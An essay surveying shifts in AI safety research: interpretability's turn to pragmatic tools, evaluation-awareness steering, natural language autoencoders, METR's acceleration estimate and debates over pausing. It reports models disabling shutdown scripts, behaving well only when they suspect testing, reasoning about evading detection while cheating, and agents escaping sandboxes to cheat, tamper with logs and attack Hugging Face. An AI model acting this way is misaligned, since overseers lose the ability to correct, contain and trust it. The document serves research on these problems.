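Researchers choose an intermediate goal that would help AGI go well, which the team calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards that goal. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, the proxy could be to give a model a hidden aim and ask colleagues who don't know it to work it out. The team judges a proxy by whether success on it would make the researchers believe they had come closer to the real goal. The team warned that optimising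 too hard for even a good proxy can mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector that catches only models thinking "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

The team still saw a place for curiosity but wanted researchers to set a time limit on it. Its own target was two weeks, after which researchers should try to show that an insight predicts something or helps with some task. If they can't, they should normally drop the work or extend the time once.

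Researchers should also start with the simplest method that might work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team first read its chain of thought. The model had been told to finish some maths problems and also to allow the shutdown, and it seemed confused about which took priority. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown did, Gemini always complied. The team stopped there, without using interpretability tools in the usual sense. A follow-up by another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so confusion about priorities may not explain the behaviour in every model.

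The team's main example was an evaluation-awareness study at Anthropic, where five people under Jack Lindsey were helping to check Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but only because it had become much better at noticing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

Lindsey's group used a steering vector to suppress this awareness. Researchers record a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, in this case one that resembles a test and one that doesn't, and subtract one from the other. The difference, *v*, roughly represents the idea of being tested. They then subtract some multiple of it while the model works:

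$$x' = x - \alpha v$$

With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. This could in principle be a side effect, if the vector also contained something related to bad behaviour and subtracting it made the model behave worse instead of making it less suspicious. DeepMind's team didn't think this had happened but said it was important to check. One commenter asked whether Anthropic could instead steer the model to believe it was always being tested, to get the 0% rate in ordinary use.

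A vector from a single pair of prompts did better than SAEs at this, although the DeepMind team would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would help. Nanda also opened a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with this study. The study supports the advice to try simple methods first but fits the advice about proxy tasks less well, because by Google DeepMind's account the project started when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model. Lindsey told the team that he finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. DeepMind replied that his group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot to find, so most researchers shouldn't expect the same approach to work for them.

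### Objections to the change

The most substantial objection came from a commenter who argued that thinking about impact steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin, the commenter said, could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and would probably have done worse work if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. The commenter saw the post as part of a wider trend in which safety researchers had stopped trying to solve alignment and were mostly producing evidence to show politicians. The commenter considered evaluations a clearer example of this trend than DeepMind's new programme, but thought the programme might move in the same direction.

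A defender answered that most progress comes from modest improvements. Monitoring a model's reasoning, AI control and similar work could each prevent a catastrophe, the defender said, though perhaps nobody could be sure in advance that they would. The critic wanted that assurance, and thought that engineering of this kind might succeed but would mean relying on luck, and could also do harm. The critic considered agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability almost the only parts of AI safety that were reliably good. They disagreed mainly about whether it is acceptable to depend on methods that nobody fully understands, and a new AGI forecast wouldn't resolve that.

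The team had anticipated some of this. It agreed that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it. It said its members disagreed about how much, but it expected too many people to choose such work anyway because researchers enjoy it. When asked, in effect, whether it was just giving up, the team replied "Maybe?" and said it had given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making AGI go well. David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, published a separate reply defending curiosity.

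Other readers thought the change had come late. One had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems, called the outcome entirely foreseeable, and blamed it on the field's excessive admiration for Chris Olah. Another had announced a similar move of their own almost a year earlier because ambitious interpretability didn't seem to be working.

A more technical objection concerned which models to study. The post advises exploring real behaviour in the best current models and cautions against general exploration in model organisms, whose artificial quirks may not appear elsewhere. A commenter replied that today's models are misleading in another way, because they don't guard against researchers' techniques. For example, researchers can start a model's answer with words like "My secret plan is" and see how it continues. This works well now, but a smarter model might recognise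 the trick. The commenter suggested training a model to expect it, then comparing the technique with methods that examine the network's internals. A response to the comment accepted model organisms for testing a specific prediction like this but not for open-ended exploration, and the two sides largely agreed.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, argues that the approach combines the disadvantages of two kinds of research. Looking inside a model takes more effort than observing its behaviour, but interpretability researchers now have to beat behavioural methods at practical tasks. The projects that do so will survive, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model. DeepMind could reply that a task can itself measure understanding, as in the search for a hidden aim. But that only helps if researchers pick such tasks over the easier ones that are always available.

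### From Amodei's "MRI for AI" to Anthropic's new priorities

In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's negative results on SAEs, Anthropic was still enthusiastic about the ambitious aim. Amodei wrote that recent progress made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would reveal most of a model's faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, and said he would "bet strongly" on having it within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic had also set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

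His evidence included an exercise in which one Anthropic team secretly gave a model a fault and several other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools. DeepMind later cited the same kind of exercise as a good proxy task, but simply searching the training data for suspicious documents had also been effective.

Amodei worried about time because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, whereas 5 to 10 years from April 2025 means 2030 to 2035. He hoped that restricting chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. That would not close the gap if his earliest dates were right, but he argued that partial progress also helps and that Anthropic should work faster. The short timeline made him want more of the ambitious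 research, because he still thought it was close to working.

In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) set out a different plan for the Anthropic team. Lindsey writes that the team had historically focused on fully understanding how models work, by breaking them into readable components and tracing how these interact, but that a complete account had proved difficult. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying what a model is thinking at a more general level than single components.

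The loss of readable reasoning was one of its main motives. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day before Lindsey's update, warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could get worse as AI develops. In his plan, Hobbhahn had put readable reasoning first and was willing to give up a lot to keep it.

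This changes the case for trying simple methods first. DeepMind's team could easily explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown because the model's written reasoning showed its confusion. If models stop writing out their reasoning, reading their activations may be the only way to recover it, even if the tools are imperfect. The team's rule already allows more complicated methods once simple ones fail.

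Anthropic also needed interpretability to investigate misbehaviour, after models had attacked real people's systems and tried to hide things they were not allowed to do. Investigators often need to know what the model was thinking when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced it. When a company has to explain an incident to the public, it can't wait for researchers to reverse-engineer the whole network.

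Some longer-term work has continued. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* includes a new kind of SAE. In August, Turner and colleagues published a study of a one-layer model that tried to distinguish the connections a network uses in its computation from those that are side effects of fitting many concepts into a small space. If researchers could reliably identify the side effects, they could hope to remove them and interpret the remaining connections. Lindsey also kept basic research on how models think and generalise among the team's priorities.

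### Natural language autoencoders

The team was having more success with tools that turn activations into ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced one in May. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), like an SAE, compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is a written explanation instead of a list of feature strengths. It uses three copies of the same language model:

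1. Researchers run text through one copy, which they leave unchanged, and record an activation.
2. A second copy, the verbaliser, receives the activation and writes an explanation of it.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. The researchers score the result by how close the reproduction is to the original, and train the verbaliser and reconstructor together to improve the score.

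Nobody knows what an activation really means, but the verbaliser can be trained without that information. Each explanation is scored by how well the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. The early explanations are poor, but Anthropic found that they become more informative as the score improves. In a simple example, the explanations show that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit" before it reached that word.

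Anthropic used NLAs to check whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. In one test, the model has a chance to take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The explanations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, though the model never wrote this down. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems, the figure was 26%. In conversations with real users, it was under 1%. The low figure for real conversations is reassuring because the method would be useless if it found suspicion everywhere. But the gap makes the test results less reassuring, since a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently with a user.

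The best check was an auditing game like the ones Amodei had described. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor had to find the motivation without seeing the training data. Auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for those without one, even with other interpretability tools.

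Anthropic also reports that NLA explanations suggested Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection while cheating on a training task. It says NLAs helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

The explanations can be wrong. One NLA described a passage as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. A researcher can catch this by reading the passage, but can't check a statement about the model's private reasoning in the same way. The scoring doesn't rule out such errors either, because it rewards text that helps the reconstructor, and the two copies might use words in a way that works for reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods. *The pragmatic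 interpretability trap* adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given explanation, so in this respect NLAs give less insight than SAEs were supposed to.

They also took too much computation in May to monitor a model throughout training, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation. By December, according to Lindsey, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. The team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic had therefore not yet met Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027, although it had working tools that it lacked when he set the goal.

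### How much timelines mattered

Shorter timelines and bad results both make a long research programme less attractive, but in different ways. If *p* is the chance that the research ever works and *q* is the chance that it is ready in time if it does, the chance that it helps is

$$P(\text{helps}) = p\,q$$

A shorter timeline lowers *q*, while disappointing experiments lower *p* and may also lower *q* if success now looks further away. Cotra's 2022 forecast lowered *q* by about a quarter for a project due in 2036. Results poor enough to lower *p* from 0.5 to 0.2 would reduce the chance of helping by 60% and give a researcher good reason to look for other work even if AGI were decades away.

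Poor results seem to have mattered more to DeepMind's team than timelines did. The team thought AGI within 2 to 5 years was likely enough that it particularly valued research that would pay off by then, and it cited plausibly short timelines in its final appeal to others. But it also wrote that frequent checks against real tasks would be worthwhile even if AGI were 20 years away, since long projects usually advance through shorter steps. The team said that either wanting results within about ten years or believing in such checks was enough to support much of its approach. It had already cut back on SAEs in March because of its experimental results, so timelines don't explain why it lost confidence in its old programme. They probably did make the team more eager to change the whole programme and to persuade others.

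Amodei's essay reached the opposite conclusion from similar or shorter timelines. He thought the research was succeeding, so he wanted to speed it up. Anthropic's later change came after another year and a half of work in which a complete explanation remained difficult. Among the reasons for the change, Lindsey puts current needs first: detecting what models no longer write down and explaining incidents that have already happened. These needs depend on how capable models have become, which also shortens timelines, but a company would have to deal with them even if progress stopped.

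One reader of DeepMind's post accepted that timelines were short but objected to the response. The reader sensed a mood in the field that there was no longer time for the real work, so people should do what they could in the time left. If so, the reader argued, interpretability researchers should first consider moving into activism and policy to gain more time. This argument, which is close to MIRI's reasoning, is persuasive only to someone who thinks the ambitious research would succeed with more time, which DeepMind's team had come to doubt.

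### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had studied neurons with Olah at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this doubt rested on a mistake. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents a working hypothesis that researchers can read most neurons directly, without an SAE. He thinks researchers turned to SAEs because they misread a few early examples as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily.

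In the image classifier InceptionV1, one neuron famously responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements that help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the network had been mixing concepts because it lacked space, retraining it at the same size shouldn't have helped.

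He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks, one neuron might respond to all cars, while larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car. If the superposition explanation is right, neurons in small networks should combine cars with something unrelated.

Cammarata also withdraws his earlier evidence. In 2020 he and Olah published a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog-detecting neurons, as if the network were storing it there to recover later. He now says no later part of the network recovers it, and he knows of no other published example with the right structure.

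For language models, he made a preliminary survey of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The survey counts a neuron's "poles", apparently its positive and negative responses, separately:

| What the pole responds to | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main thing, often with small related extras | about 90% |
| Two related things | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Earlier estimates were far lower. In a 2023 study of a one-layer model, Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't even form a guess. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools as well as newer models. For example, one neuron responded to the *Titanic* and, apparently, to several unrelated things. Many of these were places where the next word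 was "boat", a pattern the old tool missed because it used only earlier words.

He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually acquires related uses. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had watched the neuron develop could see how these uses were connected, even though they might seem unrelated in the finished neuron.

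The percentages depend a good deal on Cammarata's judgement about what counts as one thing and how weak a response must be before he ignores it. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to his supporters' hats. A researcher who already expects neurons to make sense may also be too quick to find a connection between two uses of a neuron, so it would help to have people label neurons without knowing the hypothesis. In some small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of the strong responses were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against treating any such score as precise, and says he included one partly because early readers wanted a number. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

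Two months earlier, Turner and colleagues had taken the opposite view, treating each neuron as contributing to several features. Their model had only one layer, so both accounts could be right about the networks they describe. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. His interest shows that the essay was influential, but not that it is correct.

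If Cammarata is right, DeepMind's March 2025 finding that a linear probe beat an SAE at detecting harmful intent would still hold, but it would be evidence against SAEs rather than against understanding networks. The team gave superposition as one of its reasons for giving up on complete reverse-engineering, and would have to reconsider that reason. In the terms above, *p* would go back up, and *q* might too, since Cammarata expects large numbers of AI agents to run the experiments.

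Other reasons for the change would remain. Knowing what each neuron responds to would still leave much unknown about how billions of connections produce a decision over a long task. Anthropic would also still need to investigate incidents and monitor models that no longer write out their reasoning. Readable neurons might make both jobs easier. To test this, auditors could look for the hidden motivation in Anthropic's altered Haiku model using only its neurons, and compare their success rate with the 12 to 15% achieved with NLAs.

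## Responses to forecasts of one to two years, autumn 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team now wanted results within 6 to 18 months. In November 2026 some people went further and advised the field to drop most work that would take more than a year to produce results. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

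METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and notes that METR took no payment. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they examined performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

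METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. Its best estimate was that progress since then had been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, or about two years of earlier progress in one. The result depends a good deal on the method. Suppose AGI needed another four years of progress at the old pace, and the new pace stayed constant:

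| Estimate | Speed compared with the old pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 2.1 years |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 2.7 to 1.4 years |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 3.6 to 1.4 years |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 2.9 years |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

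METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would raise the pace from 1 to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which matches the figure the AI Futures Project used in its November forecast. With the 1.4 estimate, the same calculation gives only about 1.3.

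Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the speed-up extends to messier work. This uncertainty is easy to miss in short summaries such as the one in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which reports that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But according to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. If it does rise, the times in the table are too long.

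Outsiders can't check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. The missing evidence might not settle the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about it.

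METR also published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

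### The break-in at Hugging Face

The other new evidence was an attack that AI agents carried out without being told to. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off environment, but about 1,200 used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

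OpenAI let three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), and said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on every problem, according to Greenblatt (2026). They then spent days researching how to make the scoring program accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

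In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. The attack mostly bears on how dangerous AI is rather than when AGI will arrive. Agents that can organise several days of joint research are probably closer to automating research than most people had assumed, which is some reason to shorten a forecast. But someone who still expected AGI in 2040 would have had almost as much reason to be alarmed by agents that escaped their test environment to cheat.

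### Jurkovic's advice for the next 6 to 12 months

After METR's assessment, several well-known people published shorter forecasts, though many others remained sceptical. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. He connected this forecast directly to what he wanted people to do, which he had not done in 2024, when he joined the US government.

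Nikola Jurkovic, the forecaster who had told theorists in 2025 to build credibility with AI companies, drew the most detailed practical conclusions. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), published on 13 November, he estimated a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody deliberately slows down, with AI automating much of AI research in 2027. He cited METR's assessment as substantial evidence for this, and also cited a calculation by Greenblatt. Both Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project put real progress a few months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario Jurkovic already considered extremely aggressive.

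His argument runs as follows. The leading company may not solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving AI. In a substantial share of the futures where it doesn't, people can avoid a catastrophe only if companies pause or slow down sharply in the next 6 to 12 months. Most non-technical people in AI safety were working on plans that were unlikely to pay off that soon, so he thought they should switch to one of three others:

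- Persuade AI companies to pause or slow down without waiting for a government.
- Lobby California for a law or an executive order that would make them do so.
- Lobby Congress or the Trump administration, but only if the next six months bring an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

Jurkovic wanted technical researchers outside the companies to prepare for a pause by measuring AI progress, how much of AI research is automated, and how companies divide their computing power. He also wanted them to work inside companies to investigate incidents, misalignment and hidden abilities, and thought company staff could help by giving them all the access and time they needed. He still wanted some people to work on alignment and control, especially for the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence did come soon. He included in that work persuading companies to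 spend more on safety, for example by keeping models' reasoning readable.

His case is unusually clear by the tests for judging whether timelines caused a change, because he has dated forecasts from before and after and a stated reason for the difference. His earlier post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, assumed a median of 2027 for AGI. In February 2026 he added a note to the post moving the median to the end of 2029, because his predictions for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish". On 17 November he moved it back to about the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment.

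The same dates show how hard his advice would be to follow. Someone who began a two-year policy project in February and trusted his median would have expected to finish almost two years before AGI, but by November would have expected to finish just after AGI arrived.

The forecast for superintelligence is also less certain than METR's figures. METR measured how fast models are improving now, but to reach a date of early 2028, Jurkovic also has to assume that superintelligence follows AGI within a few months. He said his conclusion allowed for uncertainty about this, but people who expect a slower transition would also expect to have more time for the work he wanted them to drop.

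One reader objected that if California imposed a pause, the companies could move their headquarters and staff to another state, or stop serving Californians. Jurkovic answered that this would also slow them down, because they would probably lose months of progress, many employees and many customers. He may be right about those losses, but a competitor already based elsewhere would avoid them. California did show some willingness to act on 16 November, when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

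Jurkovic thought that verifying what chips are doing would matter most for extending an American pause to the rest of the world. For an American pause alone, he thought outside evaluators could do most of the checking with the kind of access companies had already granted. He was also open to campaigns against new data centres, since blocking new sites might slow the largest training runs considerably. His evidence was an estimate from Claude that 50 to 70% of the computing power used in those runs had come online in the past year. That is weak support for a campaign, and he acknowledged that the subject wasn't quite his field.

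In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had already raised a more basic worry, that people were discussing how to verify companies' promises before there was much to verify. Companies didn't make standard, precise claims about safety, and there was no agreed method for measuring whether a model would try to escape control. A model might do well on alignment tests because its training had taught it to game them. Evaluators can measure computing power without solving these problems, but an agreement that lets a company resume once its models are safe would need someone to decide when they are safe.

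Some people would rather save a pause for the most dangerous moment, in case companies will agree to it only once. Jurkovic saw pausing as a set of smaller actions that companies could practise, most of which would get easier with precedent. He expected more incidents to bring sudden waves of pressure, and thought the results would depend on what people were ready to ask for. For the period up to July 2027, he gave a 50% chance that another attack like the one on Hugging Face would make a company lose days of work, and a 60% chance of the most expensive cyberattack in history, with damage above $10 billion. The second would probably meet his condition for lobbying in Washington.

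### Staff who left and staff who signed

Some researchers had stopped working for AI companies before METR published anything about Anthropic. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits his resignation with drawing attention to AI safety. By early October, David Robinson had also left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

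Coxon and Robinson complained about the danger and about how the companies were behaving. Both complaints would make sense if AGI were 15 years away, and none of the reported reasons was a predicted date for AGI. Short timelines may have made their decisions feel more urgent, but that is an interpretation. METR's assessment can't have been the cause, because it came out later, on 5 November.

People who stayed had some of the same fears. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories mentioned that companies believed they could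 be close to automating AI research, so timelines were part of the reason for their request. They did not ask any company to stop alone, which they said competition made difficult. Ilya Sutskever, who once led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Leike, wrote in support that people should build these tools before they need them.

### The argument over "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought the mood had swung too far towards leaving AI companies and stopping development. In "Against SURA", an essay from around the start of November, he called this position "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. According to Alexander, supporters of SURA believe that companies that take the danger of misaligned AI seriously must stop even if their rivals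 will carry on, that employees who take it seriously should quit whether or not they work on safety, and that a country should restrict AI even if others won't.

Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a pause that everyone agrees to. MIRI's campaign for an international halt also falls under Plan A. But he thought Plan A would probably fail, and that a large share of the futures that go well depend on what happens after it does. He calls the alternative Plan C. As its critic Vitalik Buterin summarises it, the more careful companies build up a lead, pause among themselves just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, and use the remaining time to make one system safe. They release it at the last moment before a careless company catches up.

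Under Plan C, it matters a great deal who works at the leading companies, because if everyone worried about alignment resigns, the people left to do the final work will be those who worry least. Carlsmith joined Anthropic partly because someone would have to do this work even after a halt. Alexander believed that SURA would damage Plan C and even make Plan A less likely. He also thought SURA had become the consensus among rationalists and effective altruists, the communities that much of the field comes from.

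A simple model shows where people disagree. Let *a* be the chance of an agreed pause, *A* the chance that things go well with one, and *C* the chance that they go well without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is *aA* + (1 − *a*)*C*. If a campaign raises *a* by *x* but lowers *C* by *y*, the overall chance changes by

$$x(A-C) - (1-a-x)\,y$$

Suppose *a* = 0.2, *A* = 0.9, and a wave of resignations raises *a* by 5 percentage points. If *C* is 0.5, the campaign does more harm than good once it lowers *C* by more than about 2.7 points. If *C* is only 0.1, the campaign could lower it by up to 5.3 points, more than half of its original value, and still be worthwhile. So supporting SURA is less risky for people who think alignment is nearly hopeless in a race than for people who think it is quite likely to succeed.

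Two people who both expect superintelligence in 2028 can reach opposite conclusions about whether to resign, because shorter timelines affect the calculation in two opposing ways. With less time to negotiate, *a* is lower and Plan C matters more, as Alexander says. But companies also have less time to make their systems safe, so *C* falls and a pause becomes more valuable.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI closely, agreed that Plan A might well fail and that people should prepare for that, which he considered Alexander's strongest point. His main objection was that *y* may not be positive. He expected reasonable versions of SURA to help Plan C on balance, though he wasn't sure, and thought that people who resign and raise the alarm clearly have an effect. He also argued that the world as a whole should support both plans but each person need not, since some can campaign while others do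 alignment research. Finally, he argued that anyone who keeps helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason, and that Alexander had not given a good enough one.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), Geoffrey Irving of Resolution argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause and had admitted as much deep in his own essay. Irving offered a more specific version, in which a company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments on making AI more capable. The company defines the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. Its researchers move to alignment or products instead of losing their jobs. If no other company follows, it resumes training.

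This addresses much of the worry about Plan C, since the company keeps its staff and can return to the race. It loses some of its lead, but gains alignment research that it would otherwise have done later or not at all. Irving also disputed the idea that companies would find it easier to promise a pause if the promise depended on their rivals pausing too. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies rarely do. His own plan requires a similar judgement about when to resume, but the company makes it after it has already paused.

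Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, raised a moral objection, though with only medium confidence. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he compared Plan C to the cruder belief that America should race ahead and dominate. The tone is very different, he wrote, but both hold that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that the good guys should therefore build it first. He cited an essay in which Alexander had praised logical debate because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin argued that racing to build AI first is more like violence. Every company and country can believe it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, they create the race they say they fear.

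In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander said he had repeatedly put a mutual pause first and a pause among the most careful companies second. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree on one. Pace still found his position distasteful, but didn't want the number of Alexander's critics to settle the argument.

After these exchanges, the two sides disagreed less than their essays' titles suggest. Alexander and his critics preferred an agreed pause to a race, and Irving accepted that a company that paused should resume if others did not follow its example. Mowshowitz thought the practical differences were smaller than they first appeared. The two sides still disagreed about whether a company should stop before its rivals have promised to, and whether people who work on safety there should stay.

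### Anthropic pauses general releases

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. This is much less than Jurkovic or Irving had asked for, because a company can keep training a model it doesn't release. Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought people could build AI safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI wasn't possible.

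Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project called the essay a step in the right direction. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he rejected what he took to be the essay's assumption that a slowdown in the United States alone could make the risk very small. He thought reducing the risk that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. His proposal is similar to Irving's conditional pause, but applies to countries rather than companies.

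It is hard to show that safety advocates influenced the decision. Jurkovic had called for lobbying the companies only 17 days earlier, and Amodei was moving in this direction before that. By 25 September he had published the first part of his essay, and OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Cotra connected those slowdowns to the recent incidents of misaligned behaviour. Companies had reason to slow down after AI agents broke into other people's systems, even if nobody campaigned for it.

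The case for some influence is strongest for people inside the companies. The employees' July statement was called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei named his essays "We Must Pace the Frontier". He may have taken the phrase from them, and a chief executive has good reason to listen when so many people in his industry sign a statement. But the shared phrase isn't evidence that he would have decided differently without it. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI doesn't help much either, because both companies faced misalignment incidents and public pressure in the same few months.

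The pause also affects theorists outside the companies who had hoped to hand unfinished work to AI. If Anthropic and its competitors hold back their best new models, these theorists may have to work with older ones during the one or two years when they expected the most help.

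## What the changes cost and whether their reasons hold

Researchers who moved to quicker work left other work undone. To measure the loss, we would need to know how many people moved and what they would have achieved otherwise. We can easily name alignment researchers who changed direction after 2022, but counting them is hard, and most of the available data concern newcomers.

### Where people went

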